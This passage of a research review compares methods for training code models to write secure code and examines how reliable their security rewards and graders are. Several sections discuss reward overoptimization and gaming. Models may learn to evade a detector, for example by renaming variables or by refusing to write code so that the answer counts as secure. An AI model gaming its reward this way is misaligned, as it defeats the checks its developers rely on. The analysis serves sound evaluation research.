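The table gives Func-Sec@1 on the 164 test tasks, in percent.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

FALCON alone beat REAL's detector by 10.5 points at 3B and 11.6 at 7B, or about 17 and 19 tasks. Differences of two or three points amount to only a few tasks, so they are weak evidence. Many tasks in *SeCodePLT* are also variants of one another, so the number of independent tasks may be smaller than the total.

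Le and colleagues do not report scores for the untrained models, so the table can't show whether REAL's reward helped or harmed. Yao and colleagues' results put an upper limit on those scores. They found that the untrained 3B model passed the functional tests on 28.05% of the tasks and the untrained 7B model on 29.88%, and a program must pass those tests to count toward Func-Sec@1. If both teams started from the same versions of the models and prompted them in similar ways, training with REAL's reward raised the Func-Sec@1 score by at least 10.7 points at 3B and 27.2 at 7B.

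The reward as a whole helped, but its functional half may account for the entire gain. When Yao and colleagues rewarded functional tests alone, the pass rate on those tests rose to 77% at 3B and 78% at 7B. If half of the working 3B programs also passed the security tests, that model would score 38%, about the same as with REAL's detector. At 7B, 73% of the working programs would have to pass to match the detector. Neither study ran the security tests on a model trained only for function, so the contribution of REAL's detector is unknown, and at 3B it could be zero or negative. But FALCON's scores, with the same tasks and the same functional reward, show that these models could have learned more from a better security signal.

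A rough comparison with the original study suggests that the detector inflated the smaller model's score more than the larger model's. In Yao and colleagues' runs, about 60% of the 3B model's programs and 62% of the 7B model's passed both the functional tests and the detector. Le and colleagues' REAL models reached 39% and 57% with the hidden security tests in place of the detector. The change of training algorithm may explain part of the difference.

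### Rising reward and falling security at 3B

Every model's training reward kept rising, but with REAL's detector or SecCodePRM as the security term, the 3B model's Func-Sec@1 eventually declined. Le and colleagues see this as a sign of overoptimization.

The standard experiment on overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who studied models that follow written instructions. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth. They called it the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results:

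R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point lowers the gold score. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, but those scores also peaked.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors in the proxy would not alone cause such a fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the true score on average, but more slowly. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the model's outputs become less familiar. For a static detector, those outputs could be code written in a form that its rules do not cover.

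*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition of overoptimization than some other work, applying the term only when more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The 3B models fit this definition. The 7B models mostly show a weaker problem, in which a large gain in reward brings a smaller gain in security. Preference training, the method behind ProSec, can also lead to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, which may help explain why the decline was clearest at 3B.

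However, the decline doesn't prove that the 3B model learned to hide flaws. Func-Sec@1 also falls when fewer programs work, and Le and colleagues don't report functional and security results separately for these runs. The reward and the score also come from different tasks, so after 50 passes through 655 training tasks, the model may have memorized solutions that don't carry over to new ones. FALCON's models had the same number of passes and held up better, which makes memorization less likely as the main cause. Running REAL's detector on the test tasks throughout training would help separate the two explanations. If more and more programs passed the detector while more failed the security tests, the model would be exploiting the detector.

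Stopping early could avoid the decline, and Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect. In Le and colleagues' runs, the models trained with FALCON stayed closer to their starting point, so part of their lead may come from the REAL models having trained past their peak. But a team with only REAL's detector would not know when to stop, because the detector's reward keeps rising past the peak.

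### Combining detectors

Averaging REAL's detector with SecCodePRM gave almost the same results as REAL's detector alone. Adding FALCON to REAL's detector raised the score by 18.5 points for the 3B model and 13.7 for the 7B model. Both combinations with FALCON scored higher than FALCON alone at both sizes.

The formula suggests why. With REAL's detector alone, a program that passes every functional test but has a flaw the detector misses earns a reward of 1, the same as a program with a real repair. If FALCON's scripts expose the flaw, the average security score drops to 0.5 and the total reward to 0.75, so the real repair scores higher. REAL's detector can also flag a flaw that none of FALCON's scripts triggers. The two methods go wrong for different reasons, since the detector inspects the code and the scripts depend on trying the right attack.

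REAL's detector and SecCodePRM both inspect source code, and Yu and colleagues drew some of their training labels from static analyzers, so the two may accept many of the same bad programs. Their combined result is a reason not to assume that a second detector makes a reward safe, though it covers only one pair and one way of combining them. Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimization, but that research combined scores conservatively, for example by counting only the lowest. An average lets a high score from one detector offset a low score from the other.

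### Objections to the comparison

Le and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and they chose the training settings. There is no obvious sign that they treated the rivals unfairly, since all six versions shared those settings and REAL's detector had the advantage of its own tasks and code. SecCodePRM was less suited to these tasks, which are in Python and involve weaknesses such as cross-site scripting and missing authorization. Much of its training data was C and C++, where memory errors are common, so its low scores are poor evidence against learned scorers in general.

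A more serious concern is that the hidden tests resemble FALCON, since both run the program on hostile input and check what it does. Le and colleagues state that they wrote FALCON's rules from the CWE definitions without consulting the benchmark's tests, but a test task may be a variant of a training task, and a FALCON-trained model would then already have been trained against a very similar attack. Yao and colleagues' comparison of the detector with security tests was biased the other way, in favor of the detector. In both studies, the reward most like the grader performed best.

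That resemblance probably inflates FALCON's lead, but the flaws in the REAL models' programs still matter. A successful attack is evidence of a real weakness whatever reward the model trained on, while a finding from REAL's detector may be a false alarm. Each test looks mainly for the weakness that its task was designed to invite, so a model would get no credit for avoiding others. This is unlikely to have lowered the REAL models' scores much, as *SeCodePLT* reports no cases in which the models it evaluated introduced a different weakness from the intended one.

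Both models are also small and far weaker than those that now write production code. A stronger model might be better at finding the real repair, or at finding gaps in the detector. Gao and colleagues found that a language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion but did not overoptimize more. In Le and colleagues' results, the 7B model avoided the clear decline seen at 3B, but REAL's detector trailed FALCON by about as much as it had at 3B.

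## PurpCode and SecCoderX: does a second detector agree?

Writing hidden security tests requires knowing how to attack each task. A second detector can grade any program straight away, so it is an easier way to check what a model has learned. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained models against Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru and graded them partly with CodeQL. Wu and colleagues built SecCoderX, which takes its reward from a learned detector and uses other tools for grading.

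### How PurpCode learns CodeGuru's rules

Liu and colleagues developed PurpCode for an Amazon-run competition that also supported the research. They focused on Python, for which CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors, and counted only problems of medium or higher severity.

PurpCode's training starts with a stage called rule learning. A model receives a coding request along with safety guidelines and short descriptions of the weaknesses the request could lead to. It writes an analysis and then an answer. If the request is to load a YAML file, for example, the model should cite CWE-20 (improper input validation) in its analysis and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. CodeGuru checks the code, and the researchers fine-tune the model on responses that pass. The fine-tuning examples omit the descriptions, so the model has to recall the relevant rule without them.

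The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, 78,000 of which are meant to elicit insecure code. Responses normally receive a reward of 1 or 0. As in REAL's early experiments, models learned to answer without code, which always counts as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward only to responses that contain code and pass CodeGuru, and 0.8 to refusals, because some requests should be refused. This makes the expected reward for refusing higher than for trying whenever the chance of passing is below 80%. Other parts of the reward penalize refusals of harmless requests, but *SoK* warns that this kind of training can confuse refusing with secure coding.

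CodeGuru also determined what the model practiced on. The researchers started with about 92,000 code samples, kept the 7,288 that CodeGuru confirmed as vulnerable, and had a language model write tasks likely to produce similar flaws. Where a rule had few examples, the language model read the rule's documentation and was instructed to write code that broke the rule and that CodeGuru would detect. The researchers also made minor use of CodeQL, running it with CodeGuru to identify the CWEs in one of their sources. CodeQL supplied no reward, so it is close to a held-out analyzer.

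### PurpCode's scores, grader by grader

The table gives the share of secure programs, in percent, before and after both stages. On CWEval a program must also work.

| Benchmark | Grader | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 → 76.6 | 64.8 → 80.8 |
| Red-team conversations | CodeGuru | 47.9 → 79.3 | 45.8 → 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 → 98.4 | 29.2 → 94.8 |
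| CWEval (Python) | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0 → 52.0 | 40.0 → 48.0 |

The analyzer used in training also graded the results in the first two rows. CyberSecEval normally uses Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which would have been an independent grader, but Liu and colleagues considered its pattern matching inaccurate and replaced it with CodeGuru, the training analyzer.

PurpCode's gain holds under CodeQL, where it is the largest in the table. Reinforcement learning alone, with CodeGuru as the only analyzer in the reward, raised the 14B model's CodeLMSec score from 54.7% to 98.4%. A model that had only learned to write flaws that CodeGuru misses would probably not improve this much under a different analyzer.

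However, CodeLMSec doesn't check whether the code works, and *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that analyzers disproportionately classify broken code as secure. Liu and colleagues also trained the same 14B model with SafeCoder. It scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%, and it answered only 26% of harmless requests in one refusal test. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on CodeLMSec while writing little usable code. PurpCode answered 98% of the same harmless requests and kept its general coding ability, but its CWEval gain is tiny. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks. If so, the 14B model solved one more task than before and the 32B model two more.

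### CodeGuru compared with CodeQL

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues ran both analyzers on CyberSecEval programs from four other models. PurpCode was not among them, so the comparison is an argument for choosing CodeGuru and does not test the trained model. It gives these shares of vulnerable programs:

| Model | Under CodeQL | Under CodeGuru |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 5.2% |
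| o4-mini | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Both analyzers rank the models in the same order, but they mostly report different weaknesses, so they can still disagree about which programs are insecure. CodeQL most often reported values that are assigned to a variable but never used (CWE-563, 26 findings) and errors that the program detects but ignores (CWE-390, 16). CodeGuru most often reported weak cryptography (51 for CWE-327 and 49 for CWE-328), command injection (46) and resources that the program fails to release (38). Only three CWEs appear in both analyzers' top tens.

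Liu and colleagues prefer CodeGuru because its detection rates match or exceed CodeQL's, and because it found 11 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2024, compared with 4 for CodeQL. The wider coverage is a good reason to prefer it, but the detection rates are not, because without a labeled set of programs a higher rate may only mean more false alarms. A run limited to CodeQL's security queries would probably not have reported unused variables.

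They also give two examples, both debatable. In one, CodeGuru flags the outdated hash function SHA-1 and CodeQL doesn't, but the user had asked for SHA-1 by name, to build a lookup key. In the other, a program locks a file so that only one copy of itself can run, and CodeGuru reports that the file stays open. This causes a small leak when the lock fails, but when it succeeds, the program has to keep the file open because closing it would release the lock. A model trained to avoid this finding might write code that breaks the lock.

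The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the main results. It puts Qwen3-32B's vulnerable share at 5.2% under CodeGuru, while the main results for the same benchmark and analyzer imply 31.9%. The paper doesn't settle why the figures differ, but perhaps the analyzers ran only on the Python programs and the researchers divided by the number of prompts in all eight languages. If so, some other grader, presumably the benchmark's own detector, must have judged languages such as C and Rust in the main results. PurpCode-32B's gains in C (from 56% to 66%) and Rust (from 63% to 78%) would then be further independent evidence.

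CodeQL's reliability as a second detector depends on the programs it checks. Xu, Wu and colleagues ran it on 800 labeled programs from the CyberNative dataset, where it flagged 150 of the 400 vulnerable programs and 148 of the 400 safe ones, no better than chance. But *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL matched manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. That study used 41 rules, 12 of them specific to the benchmark's scenarios, and the good fit between rules and tasks probably explains much of the difference.

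### Two more models graded outside their training detector

In their comparison with rival methods, Liu and colleagues also tested ProSec with analyzers it was not trained against, which ProSec's own paper did not do. ProSec's preference pairs come from the Insecure Code Detector, while these tests used CodeGuru and CodeQL. Training the 14B model with ProSec raised its security score from 64.9% to 75.5% on CyberSecEval under CodeGuru, and from 39.6% to 52.1% on CodeLMSec under CodeQL. The model also solved two more of the roughly 25 tasks in CWEval, so it evidently learned more from ProSec than how to evade the Insecure Code Detector.

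Wu and colleagues got a different result on a five-language version of CWEval. ProSec lowered the share of programs that passed the security tests in all three models they tested, for example from 33.6% to 27.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They had to train the Qwen model themselves, on programs written by CodeLlama, so it lost the benefit of learning from its own code. But the other two models also did worse. ProSec therefore shows a gain under three static detectors and conflicting results under tests.

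Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, used CodeQL to check training data. A language model repaired real vulnerable code, and CodeQL and manual spot checks screened the repairs. Fine-tuning on tasks built from this data produced the following gains, in percentage points:

| Model | CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | CyberSecEval | CWEval, C/C++ | CWEval, Python |
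|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.1 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 15.8 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 8.7 |

Every model gained most when CodeQL was the grader, by an average of 17 points, about twice the average on CyberSecEval. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to CodeQL, although the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how much room they leave for improvement. Quan and colleagues then added reinforcement learning for the Qwen model, using a stronger language model instead of CodeQL to judge security. This brought the model's total gain to 12.8 points on CodeLMSec, which CodeQL grades, and 12.9 on CyberSecEval, so it no longer gained more under CodeQL.

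Such comparisons are still uncommon. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), for example, describes a reward that penalizes Bandit findings and an evaluation that also relies mainly on Bandit.

### SecCoderX's learned detector

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for not using an analyzer as the reward. Each tool covers only a fixed set of CWEs and languages. Many tools need code that compiles, especially in C and C++, while training tasks often ask for a single function. And tools like CodeQL take too much time and compute to run on the thousands of programs that each training step produces. Liu and colleagues at least partly solved this last problem by packing many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project, which let CodeGuru check thousands of them in under a minute. Missing coverage and code that doesn't compile are harder to solve.

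The replacement is a reward model based on Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 37,000 labeled code samples with explanations written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Like SecCodePRM, it was trained on real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Unlike an ordinary detector, it also receives a description of the CWE to look for. The CWE comes from the real vulnerable code on which each training task is based. A language model proposes projects that might need similar code and writes a task likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs in five languages.

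The reward for a program is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

Here r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the right format, and r_vul is 2 if the reward model classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. The other two terms compare the program with the untrained model's answer. r_len is 1 if their lengths are similar and falls to −2 if they are very different, and r_ast, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their syntax trees are. A secure program with the same length and structure as the untrained model's answer scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8. An insecure program of the same length scores 2, and an empty code block scores −3 even though it counts as secure. The reward doesn't use unit tests, so a program that looks similar but no longer works can still score 8.

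Wu and colleagues validated the reward model on four vulnerability datasets. Its average precision was 59.4% and its recall 81.2%, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 67.9%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4.1. Telling the reward model which CWE to look for raised its score by about four points. The datasets appear to be about half vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every program would have an F1 of about 66.7%. The reward model is better than that at telling vulnerable code from safe code, but it still rejects a lot of safe code. Its best result was on R2Vul, whose training portion Wu and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning.

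Learned detectors also make mistakes that an analyzer wouldn't. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an SQL injection that CodeGuru flagged but some language models judged safe because a variable had "trusted" in its name. A code model could exploit such an error by renaming a variable, and SecCoderX's reward wouldn't penalize the new name because its syntax comparison ignores names.

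### SecCoderX's gains and the comparison with PurpCode

SecCoderX's evaluation graded security with CyberSecEval's pattern-based detector and CWEval's security tests, neither of which was used in training. All the gains below were therefore measured independently of the training detector. The figures are the percentages of programs that each grader accepted as secure.

| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval |
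|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5 → 73.6 | 23.5 → 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4 → 68.7 | 32.8 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5 → 69.4 | 33.6 → 38.7 |

Wu and colleagues also trained the 7B model without the security reward term, a control that the REAL experiments did not include. That model scored 60.0% on CyberSecEval, slightly below the untrained model, so the learned detector accounts for the whole gain on that benchmark. It scored 36.1% on CWEval, so the other reward terms alone produced half of the improvement. The CWEval scores fit 119 tasks, which puts the full gain at six tasks, three of them due to the detector. The learned detector's effect is convincing under CyberSecEval's static detector, but under CWEval's tests it is small for this model and could easily be chance.

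The ranking of PurpCode-14B and the 7B SecCoderX model also depends on the evaluation. Under CyberSecEval's own detector, 76.5% of PurpCode-14B's programs were secure, compared with 69.4% of SecCoderX's. On CWEval, SecCoderX scored higher, with 38.7% to PurpCode's 34.5%. SecCoderX also averaged higher on effective safety rate, Wu and colleagues' function-weighted measure, with 35.8% to PurpCode's 32.0%.

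This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training methods, because PurpCode and SecCoderX started from different models, and PurpCode's security training was in Python while the tests covered five languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which had no security training, beat both with an effective safety rate of 41.8%. It scored 15 points below PurpCode on CyberSecEval but 10 points above it on CWEval. PurpCode began as a general-purpose model of the same size, so these differences don't measure the effect of its training. They do show that PurpCode did well on the second static detector but not on the security tests.

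### What agreement between two detectors is worth

A second detector's approval is informative only to the extent that it would have caught the flaws the first one missed. Suppose half the programs that newly pass the training analyzer are real repairs and half are disguised flaws, and the second detector accepts 95% of the repairs. If it misses 21% of the disguised flaws, the Insecure Code Detector's miss rate in Meta's hand-labeled sample, then 82% of the programs that pass both are real repairs. If its rules are similar to the training analyzer's and it misses 80% of the disguised flaws, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% before the second check.

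Some analyzers share rules. Liu and colleagues reproduce a warning, apparently from CodeGuru, about a risky way to run system commands, and it links to Bandit's documentation for the same rule. If Bandit graded a model trained against CodeGuru, its agreement on that flaw would only repeat the same rule. CodeGuru and CodeQL seem less alike because their most frequent findings overlap little, so PurpCode's gain under CodeQL is stronger evidence than agreement from Bandit would be. Even so, a large gain could come from the flaws that both tools cover.

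SecCoderX's reward model and CyberSecEval's Insecure Code Detector differ more, since the reward model learned from past vulnerabilities and the detector uses handwritten patterns. They can be compared directly on one of the four validation sets, which consists of ProSec data that the detector had labeled. The reward model flagged 89% of the programs the detector had flagged and, if half the set is vulnerable, about two-thirds of those it had accepted. Despite this disagreement, training against the reward model reduced the detector's findings, most likely because the trained model repaired real weaknesses. Those repairs would still be concentrated in weaknesses that are visible in the source code.

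## Weakness classes left out of training: SVEN, SafeCoder, HexaCoder and DiSCo

Two detectors often check for the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weak evidence about other weaknesses. Researchers can instead keep the same grader, train a model on some CWEs and test it on the rest. ProSec's main test used only weakness classes that the training covered.

Researchers can run such a test in two ways. They can give one trained model tasks from both trained and held-out classes and compare the gains, or they can train two models, one on data that includes the tested classes and one on data without them, and give both the same tasks. The second design requires an extra training run but is better because some classes are easier than others. Either way, the share of the gain that transfers is the gain on held-out classes divided by the gain on trained ones. If a model improves from 60% to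 90% on trained classes and from 50% to 56% on held-out ones, 6/30 of the gain transfers, or 20%.

### SVEN: fixes that people checked

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. SVEN learns two prefixes, short sequences of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, each with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. One prefix steers the model toward secure code, and the other, meant for adversarial testing, steers it toward insecure code. The training data is 803 pairs of functions, each pair containing the versions before and after a security fix. Where the fix changed the code, training adjusts the secure prefix to favor the fixed version and the insecure prefix to favor the vulnerable one. Everywhere else, a penalty on KL divergence keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, so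 that it can still write working code.

SVEN's pairs come from three public datasets. He and Vechev inspected them by hand and removed mistakes, such as a commit that only renamed a directory but had "path" and "fix" in its message. They used CodeQL only for grading, with a query for the one weakness each task was likely to produce. SVEN is therefore a reference point for how far learning from fixes generalizes when no analyzer has selected the fixes.

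The training covered nine CWEs, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and several memory errors in C. The table shows the percentage of secure programs for CodeGen-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Classes tested | Tasks | Original model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trained CWEs | 18 | 59.1 | 92.3 |
| 4 held-out CWEs | 12 | 53.4 | 77.1 |
| 13 other held-out CWEs | 17 | 49.1 | 57.3 |

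By this measure, 71% of the gain transferred to the group of four and 25% to the group of 13. The prefix for insecure code also had a weaker effect on the two held-out groups, lowering the secure share by 9 and 4 points, compared with 22 points on the trained classes.

The averages hide large differences between classes. In the group of four, SVEN improved all the tasks on unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), two of three on hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) and one of three on buffer overflows (CWE-119). On one of the three file-permission tasks (CWE-732), the secure share fell by 19.9 points. In the group of 13, five classes improved clearly:

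- output escaping (CWE-116)
- cleartext storage of sensitive data (CWE-312)
- weak cryptography (CWE-327), on one of two tasks
- unsafe XML parsing (CWE-611)
- server-side request forgery (CWE-918), where an attacker chooses the address that a server contacts, on one of two tasks

The other eight stayed about where they were, including code injection (CWE-94), log injection (CWE-117) and injection into XPath queries (CWE-643).

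On closer inspection, two of the improvements look less general. For CWE-502, the model replaced `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`, a function that never appears in the training data. He and Vechev suggest that it had learned from other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. This is transfer, but it depends on library authors choosing names that signal which functions are safe. For CWE-798, the model stopped hard-coding a password and had the program read it from a configuration file. The program compares the visitor's password directly with the stored one, so the file must hold passwords in plain text. CodeQL's query for hard-coded credentials does not flag this program, but a human reviewer probably would.

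### SafeCoder: fixes that CodeQL confirmed

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, the method compared earlier with ProSec and PurpCode. SafeCoder trains the whole model, or a small set of added weights, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and security fixes. On the tokens that a fix changed, it makes the secure version more likely with a loss of −log P and the vulnerable version less likely with a loss of −log(1 − P), where P is the probability the model assigns to the token.

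For SafeCoder, He and colleagues used CodeQL to help select the training data as well as to evaluate every result. They searched 145 million GitHub commits for likely fixes and kept about 150,000. CodeQL could analyze roughly 25,000 of these, and they counted a commit as a fix only if CodeQL reported the weakness before it and nothing after it. That left 1,211 fixes, or 465 after cleaning and rebalancing. Adding SVEN's pairs gave 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWEs in six languages, so just over a third of the training pairs had been selected using CodeQL.

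The held-out test used 15 tasks covering 10 CWEs. The table shows the percentage of secure programs from models given ordinary instruction tuning and from models whose tuning also included SafeCoder's security data.

| Model | Trained CWEs | Held-out CWEs |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 61.4 → 57.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 49.3 → 50.4 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9 → 90.9 | 63.3 → 62.8 |
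| Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 57.7 → 67.4 |

The average gain was 25.3 points on trained classes and 1.6 on held-out ones, or about 6% as large. Mistral-7B's 9.7-point gain could come from just two tasks, because one task that goes from always insecure to always secure raises the average by 6.7 points. He et al. conclude that SafeCoder does not generalize strongly across CWEs. They report only totals for the held-out classes, so readers can't tell which ones improved.

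SafeCoder's test was harder than SVEN's. SafeCoder trained on seven of SVEN's 17 held-out classes, including five that SVEN had improved, and tested on the other ten. It also used a stricter baseline, ordinary instruction tuning with no security data, which alone raised StarCoder-1B from about 30% to 100% on the three Python deserialization tasks. SVEN's gain on CWE-502 came from the same kind of task. He and Vechev had no such control, so some of that gain may not have required security training.

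One of SafeCoder's ablations also works as a test of the better design, although its purpose was to show the value of the new data. He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on SVEN's pairs alone and published the score for each task. Of the 42 tasks written for the new data, 12 involve CWEs that SVEN's pairs cover but in languages they do not (JavaScript, Java, Go and Ruby). The other 30 involve CWEs that SVEN's pairs leave out. Averaging the published scores gives these percentages of secure programs:

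| Tasks | No security data | SVEN's pairs only | All of SafeCoder's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known CWEs, new languages (12) | 33.1 | 62.7 | 92.0 |
| New CWEs (30) | 67.2 | 68.3 | 87.2 |

Half of the possible gain carried over to new languages, so the model had learned something about path traversal and cross-site scripting that did not depend on Python syntax. Only about 5% carried over to new CWEs. Six of the 30 tasks stayed at exactly 0%, including two on certificate checks (CWE-295) and one on forged requests in Java (CWE-352). With all of SafeCoder's data, five of those six rose to 99% or 100%, which shows that the model could learn the repairs but needed examples of them.

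These results come from one small model, and on 16 of the 30 tasks at least 97% of its programs were already secure, which left little room for transfer. Training on a weakness class didn't guarantee improvement on it. After training on all the data, the share of secure programs fell from 97% to 3% on a task about hashing passwords in Python and from 81% to 5% on one about SQL queries in Go, although the data covered both weakness classes.

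### Why a held-out class may not be new

In MITRE's hierarchy, injection into operating-system commands (CWE-78) is a kind of command injection (CWE-77), which belongs to the same injection family as SQL injection. Its repair keeps the visitor's text, here a folder name, separate from the command, as a parameterized query does:

```python
subprocess.run(["ls", "-l", folder])
```

(The program must still check which folders the visitor may list.) A model trained on SQL injection could therefore do well on CWE-78 without having learned general secure coding habits.

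Suppose a dataset covers eight classes. Four are injection flaws (CWE-78, 79, 89 and 94), two are memory errors (CWE-125 and 787) and two concern cryptography (CWE-326 and 327). Researchers could divide it by CWE number or by family:

| | Split by number | Split by family |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 79, 89, 94, 125, 326 | 125, 787, 326, 327 |
| Held-out classes | 78, 787, 327 | 78, 79, 89, 94 |
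| Model that learned one repair per family | Improves on all three | No improvement |
| Model with general habits | Improves on all three | Improves on all four |

The split by family can distinguish the two models, but the split by number can't, because it leaves every held-out class with a close relative in training. SVEN, SafeCoder and DiSCo all used splits by number, so their held-out results are best read as upper limits on transfer to unfamiliar weaknesses.

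Some of SVEN's gains on weakness classes left out of training may have come from training on closely related ones. CWE-119 is the parent class of out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and writes (CWE-787), and SVEN trained on both. The CWE-119 task that improved requires code that indexes a fixed array, which is nearly the same as the tasks for CWE-125. The gain on CWE-116 came from a task about filtering HTML, where the escaping that prevents cross-site scripting may have helped. But related classes don't explain all the gains, because SVEN also improved on cleartext storage and XML parsing, which have no close relatives among its nine training classes.

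Training on one weakness class doesn't guarantee transfer to related classes, either. At least five of SafeCoder's ten held-out classes had a parent or sibling in training, yet the average across the ten hardly changed. Two of these classes, leaks through error messages (CWE-209) and through debugging code (CWE-215), are kinds of information exposure (CWE-200), which SafeCoder trained on. But its test task for CWE-200 is about web links that open in a new tab. If the training examples were similar, they would not have taught a model to hide a stack trace. A stricter split would group weaknesses by how they are repaired as well as by their place in MITRE's hierarchy.

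### DiSCo: synthetic pairs that analyzers refined

DiSCo is much broader, with 9,987 Python examples covering 431 CWEs. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built prompts by combining 534 descriptions of security issues, taken from MITRE's site and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, with 75 libraries that programmers often misuse. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a vulnerable program, a secure version, an explanation of both and a task that either program would answer. CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the secure versions. GPT-4o revised the code once in response to the findings, which lowered the figure to 12.7%.

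The training has two stages. The model first learns to write a note that names a likely CWE and explains the repair, followed by the secure program. Localized preference optimization (LPO) then trains it to prefer the secure program over the vulnerable one. The preference part of the loss is −log σ(Δ − γ), with

Δ = β(ℓ_secure / n_secure − ℓ_vulnerable / n_vulnerable)

Each ℓ is the log-probability of only the tokens that differ between the two programs, each n is the length of the whole program, and γ is the margin by which the secure program should outscore the other. Another term trains the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program, so that it can still write ordinary code.

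Saqib and colleagues also used CodeQL and Bandit for grading, and counted a program as insecure if either tool reported any weakness, whether or not it was the one the task was meant to elicit. For the held-out test, they removed every DiSCo example labeled with a CWE that appears in either of two benchmarks, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval. The table gives the percentage of StarCoder2-7B's programs that were insecure.

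| Training | SecurityEval | LLMSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| DiSCo without the tested CWEs | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| All of DiSCo | 11.4 | 12.6 |

About 88% of the gain remained on SecurityEval and 89% on LLMSecEval. With SafeCoder's data, only about 5% remained in the same kind of comparison. Saqib and colleagues credit DiSCo's breadth, which is plausible because a model that has seen hundreds of kinds of flaw may learn to look for flaws in general. The note that the model writes before every program may also help, since in prompting experiments by Xu, Wu and colleagues, naming a weakness was often enough for a model to avoid it. However, when DiSCo included the tested classes, leaving the note out of training raised the share of insecure programs on SecurityEval only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.2%. No one has tested the note's effect on held-out classes.

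There is also a less encouraging explanation, which is that removing the labels did not remove the repairs. One of DiSCo's published examples has the label CWE-327, for an outdated encryption protocol. The vulnerable program contains a line like this:

```python
response = requests.get(url, verify=False, context=context)
```

The secure version uses `verify=True` and adds `timeout=10`. This example also trains the model to check certificates, which is the repair for CWE-295, and to set a time limit, which Bandit has a separate rule for. If CWE-295 were one of the tested classes, removing the examples labeled CWE-295 would leave this one in the training data.

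The refinement step probably adds many more such repairs, because CodeQL and Bandit report every weakness they find, whatever the label. With refinement, 11.4% of the trained model's programs on SecurityEval were insecure, compared with 30.7% without it. Analyzer feedback accounts for 19 of the 45 points gained, as measured by the analyzers that gave the feedback.

The grading could also inflate the result, because it counts findings in classes that remained in training. A model that learns to set time limits will have fewer findings even on tasks that test for a different weakness. The security scores also don't require working code. Saqib and colleagues found that without the term for ordinary code, the share of insecure programs fell further, to 8.0%, but the share of ordinary coding problems solved at the first attempt fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. They don't report this coding score for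 the model trained without the tested CWEs.

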